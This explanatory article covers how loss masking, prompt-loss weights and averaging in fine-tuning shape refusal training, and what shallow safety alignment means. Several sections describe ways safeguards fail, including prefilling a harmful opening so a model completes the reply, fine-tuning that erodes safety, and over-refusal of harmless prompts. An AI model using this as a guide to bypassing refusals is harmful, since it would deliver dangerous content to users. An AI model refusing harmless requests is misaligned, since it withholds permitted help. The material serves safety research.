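# How loss masking and token weighting in fine-tuning shape refusals

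## How fine-tuning assigns loss to each token

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a vast body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it may not answer a question. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example conversations where the assistant replies as they want and train the model to imitate those replies. When some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite "I cannot help with that", the model also learns to refuse harmful requests.

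A trainer fine-tuning a model to imitate example conversations has to decide, for every piece of text in the data, whether the model should learn to produce it and how heavily a mistake there should count. Each conversation contains the user's words and some formatting as well as the reply, and the same dataset may contain both one-line refusals and answers several paragraphs long. If the trainer doesn't choose, the software library's defaults apply. The choice matters more for refusals than one might expect, because a refusal is short and much of its effect depends on its first few words.

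### From a conversation to a loss

A token is a unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

A piece of code called the chat template converts a conversation into a single sequence of tokens that a model can process. It wraps each message in special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for markup, to mark where the message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. Lambert lists three traditional roles: the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user and the assistant. When it is the model's turn, the template adds the assistant header, the tokens that open an assistant message,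 and the model generates tokens until it produces an end-of-turn token.

Training uses the same sequences with the reply already filled in. At each position, the software looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the cross-entropy loss. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The software then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Pretraining uses the same loss function, as Lambert points out, but differs in its data and in which tokens carry loss.

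The common ways of distributing the loss all fit one formula. Let $y_{i,t}$ be token $t$ of example $i$, and let $w_{i,t}$ be its token weight, a number of zero or more:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})\bigr]}{\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}}$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before token $t$ in the same example (the system prompt, user prompt, header and earlier part of the reply). The top line multiplies each token's penalty by its weight and adds the results. The bottom line turns the sum into an average, so doubling every weight leaves the loss unchanged.

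A loss mask sets every token's weight to 0 or 1. The formula then reduces to a plain average over the tokens with weight 1. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train a model that ranks documents. The usual mask in fine-tuning gives weight 1 to the tokens in the assistant's reply and 0 to all others, which is called response-only loss. Lambert's reason for using it is that the model should learn to predict responses and doesn't need to predict what users type.

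Token weights can also fall between 0 and 1. The prompt loss weight, which applies to the tokens of the user's prompt, is 0 under response-only loss and 1 when the prompt counts as much as the reply. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) note in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* that Hugging Face's Transformers library offers only 0 and 1, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted fractions, with a default of 0.01, until it dropped the setting in January 2024. In their experiments, they found that a small positive weight can help when replies are much shorter than prompts.

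In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a tool for supervised fine-tuning, the default loss mask depends on how the dataset is stored. The tool computes loss only on the response when the data is stored as pairs of prompt and completion, but when it is stored as lists of messages, the loss also includes the user's messages unless the person running it turns on a separate option. Two people can therefore unintentionally train on the same conversations with different masks because their file formats differ.

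### Target tokens and context tokens

A target token is one the model is trained to predict, so it adds to the loss. A context token is one the model reads but is not trained to predict. The table below divides up a short refusal under response-only loss. The probabilities are invented, and a real tokenizer might split the words differently.

| Token | Part of the sequence | Role | Weight | Probability | Penalty |
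|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the developer's instructions, with markers | system prompt | context | 0 | – | – |
| the harmful request, with markers | user prompt | context | 0 | – | – |
| the markers that open the assistant's turn | assistant header | context | 0 | – | – |
| I | reply | target | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| cannot | reply | target | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| help | reply | target | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
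| with | reply | target | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| that | reply | target | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | reply | target | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| the marker that closes the turn | end-of-turn token | target | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The seven penalties add up to just under 6, and dividing by the total weight of 7 gives a loss of 0.85. The trainer chose the same weight for all seven targets, but the penalty for "I" is nearly thirty times the penalty for "with" because penalties depend on what the model already predicts. The end-of-turn token is a target because the model has to learn to stop. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's textbook, a small base model initially rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning it gives concise answers and ends them.

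The model predicts each token from the position just before it, so it computes the probability of "I", the first token of the reply, at the last token of the assistant header. The header is context that the model isn't trained to produce, but its last token is where the reply first starts to lean towards refusing or complying.

Context tokens therefore strongly affect what the model learns, even though they carry no loss. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes a list of numbers at every position, which is its internal representation of the text up to there. When it predicts a later token, it draws on the representations of earlier positions through attention, so the harmful request shapes the prediction of "cannot". The gradient flows back along the same path. To make "cannot" likelier after such a request, training adjusts, among other things, the parameters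 that produced the request's representation. Singh and colleagues state the general rule that masking a token removes its own loss, but the loss on later tokens can still send a nonzero gradient through its representation. The context text itself stays fixed because the training software supplies it, not the model.

Singh and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates the effect of context. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to rank tables by relevance to a question, and two of the versions were trained with loss only on the final ranking. These two versions had identical targets, but one also had a stronger model's reasoning in its context during training. Neither had that reasoning at test time. On four benchmarks that contributed nothing to the training data, the version trained with the reasoning scored 5.5 points higher on average. The result covers a single model, and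 ranking tables is very different from refusing requests.

The formula allows parts of the assistant's own reply to be context too. A trainer can mask part of a reply and put loss on the rest, as Singh and colleagues do in another of their experiments. In conversations with several turns, trainers also have to choose which replies get loss. Lambert describes two conventions, one with loss on every assistant turn and one with loss on only the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using both within one model family: the variant that answers directly gets loss on every assistant turn, and the variant that reasons first gets loss on only the final turn, including its reasoning. If the assistant refuses a harmful request in its first turn and answers a harmless follow-up in its second, the refusal is a target under the first convention but context under the second. In the second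 case, the example doesn't train the model to refuse unless the trainer also splits the conversation into separate examples, one for each reply, as the Mellum team does for up to five turns.

Masks can also go wrong by accident. Some chat templates insert an empty reasoning block into any reply that lacks one, and Singh and colleagues had to mask those tokens explicitly to keep them from becoming targets. Their first attempt to find the end of the block failed because a tokenizer may split the closing tag differently depending on the characters next to it. Starting the loss two tokens late does little damage in a 400-token answer, but in the refusal above it would exclude "I cannot" from the loss.

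### Averaging is a weighting choice

The formula divides by the sum of the weights. When examples differ in length, this division affects more than the scale of the loss.

If a dataset has 100 refusals of 20 target tokens each and 900 ordinary answers of 400 each, the refusals contain 2,000 target tokens and the answers 360,000. Token averaging gives every target token a weight of 1, so the refusals supply 2,000 of the 362,000 loss terms, or about 0.55%. Example averaging averages the loss within each example and then across examples, so the refusals hold 10% of the weight because they are 100 of the 1,000 examples. Each target token's weight is then one divided by the number of target tokens in its example, which is 1/20 for a refusal token and 1/400 for an answer token.

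| | Token averaging | Example averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one refusal token | 1 | 1/20 |
| Weight of one answer token | 1 | 1/400 |
| Share of all 100 refusals | 0.55% | 10% |
| Share of all 900 answers | 99.45% | 90% |

The refusals' share rises about eighteenfold even though the data, the mask and the model stay the same. The size of this effect depends on how long the refusals are. Twenty tokens is short for a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample refusal of 325 tokens from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. With 100 refusals of that length, token averaging would give them 8.3% of the weight, and the choice of average would hardly matter.

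Trainers who weight tokens unequally within an example can keep the examples balanced in the same way. *TAB-PO* (2026), which trains models on pairs of better and worse outputs, divides each output's weighted log-likelihood by the sum of that output's token weights. *TAB-PO* argues that long outputs would otherwise dominate training just because they contain more tokens.

Training software processes a few examples at a time and commonly averages the loss over the targets in each batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models that work on speech tokens, points out that with $N$ targets in the batch, each token's loss has the coefficient $1/N$, so a batch with few targets gives more weight to each of them. If the 1,000 examples are split into batches of ten, each with one refusal and nine answers, the refusal supplies 20 of the 3,620 terms in its batch, which is again 0.55%.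 If the trainer instead sorts the examples by length to save computation, the refusals fill ten of the hundred batches and their share over the whole pass rises to 10%, the same as if the loss were averaged by example, although the loss function hasn't changed. The same study cautions that shares of the loss, including all these percentages, may not match shares of the change in the model, because the usual optimizer, AdamW, rescales its steps using running estimates of past gradients. A tenth of the loss need not produce a tenth of the change.

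### What researchers measure

Safety fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with safe replies, usually with ordinary examples mixed in. The safe replies often come from another model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), for example, pairs 256 harmful instructions with refusals generated by Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and found that a safety share of about 3% was enough to make the model substantially safer. That share is measured in examples, so the share of loss terms depends on reply length. The general instructions came from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset, whose answers average 163 tokens by Huerta-Enochian and Ko's count. If the safe replies had averaged 20 tokens, they would have made up less than 0.4% of the loss terms under token averaging. Readers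 cannot tell how much weight training gave to refusals unless a paper reports reply lengths and the averaging method along with the proportion of safety data.

The refusal opening is the first few tokens of a refusal, such as "I cannot". Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests, and that a chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. This uniformity is one reason to suspect shallow alignment, in which safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few reply tokens.

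To see where training has changed a model, researchers compare its predictions before and after with the KL divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they part. If only two tokens were possible, and a fine-tuned model gave the first a probability of 0.9 where the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence would be 1.76. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so a careful comparison names the order. Computed at each position of a reply in turn, the divergence yields a profile of how far training has moved the model at the first token, the second, and so on.

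Behaviour needs a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply under a given attack. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack. Many of the figures come from HEx-PHI, a test set that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew up from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. It has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. Because the categories follow company policy, they range from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, and a harmful reply in one may be far more dangerous than in another. Some studies use only part of the set for testing. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), for example, uses 55 of the instructions for its defence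 and tests on the other 275.

Another language model usually judges the replies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request and the reply, and had it score the reply from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fulfils the request completely). Only replies that scored 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate. A reply that contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully meet the request scores 4, so the rate tends to understate how often models produce such content. *Safety at One Shot* still follows these scoring rules. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) replaces GPT-4 with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies, so its rates are not strictly comparable with those based on GPT-4's scores.

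The simpler method is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried a list of 49 such phrases on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After they fine-tuned the model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on ordinary Alpaca instructions, phrase matching flagged 44.6% of the replies, while GPT-4 gave the top harm score to 31.8%. Some of the difference comes from harmless replies that contain no refusal phrase. For instance, when asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one reporting that studies find no such link. Phrase matching has a worse defect for studying refusal openings. Most of the listed phrases are themselves such openings, so a reply that says "I'm sorry" and then complies would be counted as harmless.

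A model can also score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. XSTest, a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues, checks for it with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues ran 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Two of the researchers also compared different models' replies by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. The team found that too many safety examples made the models refuse safe requests.

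## Whether prompts and other text should carry loss

The case for response-only loss rests more on a plausible argument than on experiments. If a model doesn't need to write users' messages, loss on the prompt trains a useless skill and could crowd out learning to write responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko report that OpenAI's documentation for its old prompt loss weight suggested lowering the weight for extremely long prompts, to avoid putting too much emphasis on learning the prompt.

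The argument for also applying loss to prompts is that short replies give the model little text to learn from. If a dataset pairs long prompts with replies of a dozen tokens, response-only loss ignores most of the data, and a model that goes over the few remaining tokens several times may memorise them. Loss on the prompt gives the model something else to fit, which should make memorising harder. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, add that prompts carry cues about the task. They found that response-only training made models assign lower probabilities to the prompts, while reply probabilities hardly changed in most of the models they examined. They suspect that models that predict prompts less well also understand them less well, but they did not test that link directly.

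### The 2024 experiments

Huerta-Enochian and Ko ran the first systematic test of the prompt loss weight. They fine-tuned Meta's 2023 models LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, each with 7 billion parameters, using ten weights from 0 to 1 on three versions of the Alpaca data. They scored each of the sixty runs on thirteen benchmarks. In two versions of the data, replies were several times longer than prompts. For the third, the researchers swapped the prompts and replies in the long-reply examples, so the model read an answer and had to predict the question. Replies in this version averaged 15 tokens and prompts about 179.

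On the two datasets with long replies, the weight had no significant relationship with performance. On the short-reply dataset, the combined score rose and then fell as the weight increased, with a fitted peak at about 0.24. The best value depended heavily on the task. Scores for long written answers kept improving up to a weight near 1 and gained around twenty percentage points, while multiple-choice and short-answer scores gained less than two.

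The loss fluctuated more at small positive prompt weights than at zero, so the experiments didn't support the usual explanation for these gains, that a little prompt loss steadies training when replies are short. Memorisation fitted part of the pattern better. The researchers gave the models 10,000 prompts from the short-reply training set and used BLEU to measure how closely the output matched the training replies. BLEU scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. The score stayed near 80 for weights up to about 0.1 and fell above that. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not raise the combined benchmark score as much as a fractional prompt weight did. All the main runs used a single random seed, and the benchmarks covered general ability, translation and truthfulness. The researchers did not measure refusals, toxicity or robustness to rephrased prompts.

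Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared models trained with loss on the reply alone to models trained with full loss on the prompt as well, except for the chat template's markers. They tested no prompt weights in between. Their main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and seven datasets, and they repeated the comparison on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. Prompt loss helped most when prompts were long and replies short, or when there were few training examples.

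Their study is also the only one of these prompt-loss ablations with a score that partly measures toxicity. The score averages three tests: TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods; ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech; and Hendrycks Ethics, a set of moral judgements. The table shows that average beside AlpacaEval 1.0, the percentage of replies that a judge model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

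| Training data | AlpacaEval, reply loss only | AlpacaEval, with prompt loss | Safety and helpfulness, reply loss only | Safety and helpfulness, with prompt loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 16.29 | 19.52 | 47.74 | 44.62 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 13.42 | 15.11 | 43.70 | 45.29 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 21.54 | 30.77 | 42.65 | 43.96 |
| Less Tydiqa | 5.12 | 10.10 | 55.09 | 54.09 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 4.42 | 9.78 | 55.35 | 52.55 |
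| Less BBH ICL | 36.20 | 44.15 | 42.07 | 50.34 |
| LIMA | 33.06 | 32.94 | 43.29 | 43.45 |

Prompt loss raised the safety score on four datasets and lowered it on three. On average the score rose by 0.6 points, but without Less BBH ICL it fell by 0.6. The safety score also fell on the two datasets where the AlpacaEval score roughly doubled, so a trainer can't assume that a prompt weight that improves ordinary replies will also improve safety. The safety score averages three tests, so a change in truthfulness could offset an opposite change in toxicity, and none of the tests measures refusals of harmful requests. The team also didn't test rephrased prompts.

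The clearest result is that prompt loss reduced overfitting. On LIMA, a set of about a thousand curated examples, the model trained with prompt loss had a slightly higher loss on the training replies (1.45 against 1.37 without it) but a lower loss on replies from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). BLEU overlap with the training replies fell by 1 to 7 points on all seven datasets. Shi and colleagues also tried to limit overfitting with a KL penalty, which penalizes predictions that move away from the base model's. This preserved general knowledge but almost eliminated the ability to follow instructions.

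### The 2025 comparisons

Both 2024 studies gave reply tokens full weight. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the reply weight too, in a scheme they call Weighted Instruction Tuning. They tried every combination of prompt and reply weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, except zero for both, on three datasets and five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, response-only loss never gave the best average over five benchmarks, and full weight on both prompt and reply did so once. The best weights beat response-only loss by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, with nine gains under 5% and six above 10%.

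These figures make response-only loss look worse than it is, because each comparison sets it against the best of 34 other settings, chosen on the same benchmarks that supply the scores. Even if the weights made no difference, response-only loss would be expected to win less than one comparison in fifteen. Masking the prompt does rather well by a fairer measure, which is the best prompt weight for each of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. That weight was zero in 32 combinations and above zero in 43. Chance alone would have given about 11 zeros, since only 5 of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero.

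Some of the advantage over the convention may come from the lower reply weights. The scheme divides the loss by the number of tokens with non-zero weight, not by the sum of the weights, so when the prompt weight is zero, a reply weight of 0.4 multiplies the whole loss by 0.4. This may change how far training moves the model, but not which tokens it learns from. The best setting for Mistral-7B on the largest dataset had a prompt weight of zero, so its 1.57% gain can't come from prompt loss.

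Findings also differ on when prompt loss helps. In the 2024 experiments, it helped most with short replies. Chatterjee and colleagues report that higher prompt weights tended to suit datasets whose replies were long relative to their prompts, but that correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only three datasets.

Their study did measure robustness to rephrased prompts. They took 5,000 prompts from the cleaned Alpaca data, with variants that kept the meaning but changed the spelling, wording or format, and calculated how much each model's behaviour changed between variants. Response-only loss produced the least sensitive model in only one of fifteen pairings, and it often made a model more sensitive than its base model. Lower reply weights consistently reduced sensitivity. This is relevant to refusals because attackers often reword harmful requests, but the prompts tested were ordinary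 instructions. The experiments measured neither refusals nor toxicity, so the paper's closing suggestion that loss design could reduce adversarial vulnerabilities is an inference.

*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic maths problems in nine languages, with and without prompt loss, and tested each version on 250 school problems per language. Average accuracy was 39.4% with prompt loss and 38.7% without. When English and French were excluded, the averages were 31.8% and 29.7%, and the team suggests that predicting the prompts helped the model learn languages it had rarely seen. However, prompt loss raised accuracy in Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu but lowered it in Igbo, Hausa, English and French, and the six-point gain in Yoruba is more than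 enough to account for the difference in the overall average. The study measured only maths accuracy.

### Evidence with safety as the outcome

None of these four studies counts refusals of harmful requests, and no ablation from 2025 or 2026 appears to both vary prompt loss and count such refusals. Two 2026 papers come closer by changing which tokens carry loss and then measuring safety.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) masks individual tokens instead of whole segments. The method uses two reference models, one with degraded safety and one tuned for usefulness, to decide which tokens of a fine-tuning dataset to discard. Using only the first model improved safety but made the fine-tuned model much less useful on the task, while using only the second improved usefulness but not safety. A mask can therefore change safety considerably with the same examples, but this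 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking prompts.

The other result comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, in which O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop bad behaviour in fine-tuning data from spreading to a model's ordinary behaviour. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia base model. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave unsafely when the new token marks the context and normally otherwise. After general fine-tuning on 200,000 conversations, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 more that had the new token in the system prompt and were full of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice. When tested without the token, the model misbehaved 17% of the time on six tests of broader misbehaviour,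 against 41% for a model that had the same system prompts but no such midtraining.

The new token stayed in that model's training text, but its loss was masked to zero wherever it was the next token to predict. The model therefore learned what tends to follow the token but was never trained to produce it. To check whether this mattered, the researchers trained a second version with the same data, tokenizer and settings, but no mask at any stage. The masked version was "markedly safer" on average across five variants of the advice data. It was also slightly more capable, and it picked up harmless features of the data, such as replying in German, about as readily as the unmasked version.

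The two versions behaved equally well before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice. The mask's benefit appeared only in how the effects of that later training spread, so a safety test run straight after midtraining would have missed it. O'Brien and colleagues don't know why the mask matters. The comparison used one model size, and the wider method was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the mask's effect may also depend on the model. One of the team's tests uses 313 forbidden requests, but the experiment did not test refusal training. It trained the model to give bad advice in a marked context, and the masked token was an artificial label, unlike the words of a harmful request.

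### What prompt loss could do to refusals

With no direct experiment, the likely effects on refusals have to be inferred from how the loss works and from results on other tasks.

Prompt loss trains the model to produce the harmful requests in the safety data as well as the refusals that follow them. Shi and colleagues warn that training on toxic instructions may lead to undesirable outputs, but they did not test this. The danger is easy to overstate, because a request usually contains less harmful material than an answer would, and the added loss trains the model to write the request in the user's message, not in the assistant's reply. Prompts that contain long harmful passages would be more worrying. The inoculation result also gives some reason for caution, because in that case safety did depend on whether the model only read a token or learned to produce it. A trainer who wants prompt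 loss for other reasons could avoid the problem by applying it only to the ordinary examples, since weights can differ between examples.

Putting loss on the prompt reduces the refusal's share of an example's total weight, especially when the refusal is much shorter than the prompt. If a 20-token refusal follows a 200-token request, the refusal carries 9% of the example's weight at a prompt weight of 1, 50% at 0.1 and 91% at 0.01. A 325-token refusal after a 20-token request carries 94% even at a prompt weight of 1. The change across a whole dataset may be smaller than the 9% figure suggests, because long answers can already carry most of the weight. In the earlier illustration with 100 short refusals and 900 long answers, adding a fully weighted 200-token prompt to every example would cut the refusals' share under token averaging from 0.55% to 0.36%.

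*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a real case in which the length of examples outweighed their number. The researchers tested whether further fine-tuning on a mix of harmful and harmless conversations would undo a model's safety training. When 20% of the conversations were harmful, the harmful answers made up only 7% of the tokens that carried loss, because the harmless conversations were longer and often had several turns. But the safety training did not survive even when none of the conversations was harmful. A small share of the loss is therefore a poor guide to how much damage fine-tuning will do, and it may also be a poor guide to how much good a few refusals do. No study has measured how many refusals a model loses when long prompts dilute the refusals' share of the loss.

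The best evidence for prompt loss is that it reduces overfitting, but all of that evidence comes from ordinary tasks. Refusals seem a natural candidate for the same benefit, since Llama-2-7B-Chat opens nearly all of its refusals with one of two phrases. A model that has memorised a stock reply to a narrow set of requests might fail to refuse a reworded version, or might refuse a harmless request that looks similar. Prompt loss could reduce both problems if it makes the model attend more to what the request means. It could equally weaken a reliable refusal habit, and results on the general-purpose benchmarks can't show which effect occurs.

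This possible benefit is also in tension with the dilution. In Huerta-Enochian and Ko's short-reply data, where prompts and replies have roughly the relative lengths of a long request and a short refusal, memorisation stayed high until the prompt weight passed about 0.1. At that weight, the prompt in the example above already counts as much as the whole refusal. When refusals are long and requests short, there is little dilution, but the experiments also give little reason to expect a benefit from prompt loss.

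Some indirect evidence comes from altering the prompts while leaving the loss unchanged. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled or misspelled words in the training instructions, which should also make it harder to overfit to them. In one comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 human-written instructions and replies. Shuffling a quarter of the words in each instruction lowered the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen from 87.4% to 84.0%, compared with 85.4% for the untuned base model. On a second dataset, the same degree of shuffling lowered the share only from 91.1% to 90.6%. The effect on toxicity is small and varies between datasets, and the study didn't test refusals.

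### Earlier turns, end markers and reasoning

The same choice arises for text that the assistant wrote, but there is even less evidence about it. No ablation seems to have compared refusals with these segments masked and unmasked, so what follows is inferred from the loss.

Putting loss only on the last reply does not train the model on refusals earlier in the conversation. But if the user repeats a harmful request and the last reply refuses again, this trains the model to keep refusing. Putting loss on every assistant turn would train both refusals, but it would also train the model to imitate any earlier mistaken reply. Trainers who deliberately include a harmful reply to teach a model to recover from it therefore have reason to mask that reply.

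The end-of-turn token makes up a larger share of a short refusal than of a long answer. In the refusal shown earlier, it was one of seven targets. A rule that masks all template markers would remove it from the loss along with the markers around the prompt. The model would then learn to write the refusal but not to stop after it. Depending on its other training, it might ramble harmlessly or go on to answer the request.

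Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the final refusal can be a tiny part of the loss. If 480 tokens of reasoning come before a 20-token refusal and every token has equal weight, the refusal gets 4% of the weight. Masking the reasoning gives the refusal all the weight, but then the model learns to refuse after reasoning supplied by the training data without learning to produce such reasoning itself. In use, the model has to write its own reasoning, which may not lead to a refusal.

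Loss on the reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal either, because the model still has to act on that reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traces part of the safety failure in reasoning models to particular attention heads that suppress refusal. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling as few as 3% of the refusal-suppressing heads lowered the probability of harmful output to below 10%. The researchers changed a model that was already trained and did not vary its loss, so they did not test whether a different mask would have kept those heads from forming.

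## What it means for a refusal to be shallow

Qi and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow if training changed the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A model with shallow alignment can refuse every harmful request in a test and still write the harmful answer once something gets it past the opening words. They call alignment deep if the model can recover after a reply has started harmfully.

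"Shallow" describes where in a reply training changed the model's predictions, while "deep" describes what the model does after starting a harmful reply. Researchers often treat one as evidence about the other, but a model could in principle recover from a harmful start even if training changed its predictions late in the reply only slightly.

### The extreme case

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful reply to it, $h_1$ the reply's first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. The probability that the model writes the whole reply is

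$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training drives the probability of the harmful reply's first token, $h_1$, to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The product is 0, so the model never writes the harmful reply unaided. If someone supplies $h_1$, the model completes the reply with certainty. A model with both probabilities at 0 would look the same in an ordinary test, because neither model would begin a reply with $h_1$.

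In real models, refusals and harmful replies can both begin with "I", so training may have to change several tokens to separate them. The probability of a harmful opening also rarely reaches zero. Suppose it is 0.001 and a harmful opening always leads to a harmful reply. A test that takes one reply to each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions would probably find no harmful replies, but someone who sampled 1,000 replies to a single request would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

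Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalize this definition in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They call alignment shallow if the model's predictions closely match the training data up to some early position and are nearly the same as the base model's after some later position. Their definition puts no upper limit on the later position, so it doesn't specify how many tokens count as "a few". It makes more sense to treat depth as a matter of degree.

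### The founding evidence

Qi and colleagues tested how much the stock refusal openings of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma reduce harmful replies on their own. They gave the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, the start of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI instructions that got a harmful reply.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
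|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With no supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions. The best opening therefore brings a base model's rate of harmful replies close to that of a safety-trained model. More explicit openings work better. An apology alone can lead into almost anything, but most natural continuations of "I apologize, but I cannot" are refusals, and the base model learned these from ordinary text in pretraining.

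The experiment shows that training could make a model pass this test by changing only its opening tokens. It doesn't show that real safety training takes this shortcut. The scoring also favors the base models, since only a reply that fully meets the request counts as harmful. A base model that writes "I cannot" and then goes off topic counts as safe.

To see what training had changed, Qi and colleagues measured each chat model's KL divergence from its base model, token by token, on the same harmful answers. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote these answers, one for every HEx-PHI instruction. At position 20, for example, both models predict the next token given the same 19 harmful tokens. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

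The choice of harmful text matters because the two models would tend to make similar predictions at later positions in a refusal anyway. A base model can continue a refusal that has already begun. Similar predictions in the middle of a harmful answer are more worrying, because safety training should change what the model predicts there, and for the most part it didn't.

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, measured how early refusals begin in a model's replies. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct 800 queries from six kinds of attack, and 480 of the replies contained refusal wording. In 478 of those, the wording appeared within the first five tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version refused 443 times, again with only two refusals after the fifth token.

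A model that refuses promptly will rarely refuse late, so late refusals should be counted as a share of the replies in which the model had not already refused. The smaller model got past the fifth token without refusing in 322 replies, and it refused later in two of them (0.6%). Some of those replies may have been harmless, with nothing to refuse, but the attacks still gave the model many opportunities to refuse late.

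### What shallowness is not

A shallow refusal can be long. The 325-token refusal quoted in the first section comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models in which Qi and colleagues found shallow alignment. Most of it is continuation that the base model could probably have supplied. A deeply aligned model's refusal might be only six words long.

Whether a model uses stock phrases is also separate from whether its refusals are shallow. A model that opens every refusal with the same words could still stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. Qi and colleagues later trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to do this using refusals the same model had written, presumably with the usual openings. Varied wording alone offers no protection, since a model could have fifty ways to begin a refusal and no tendency to refuse after any other beginning.

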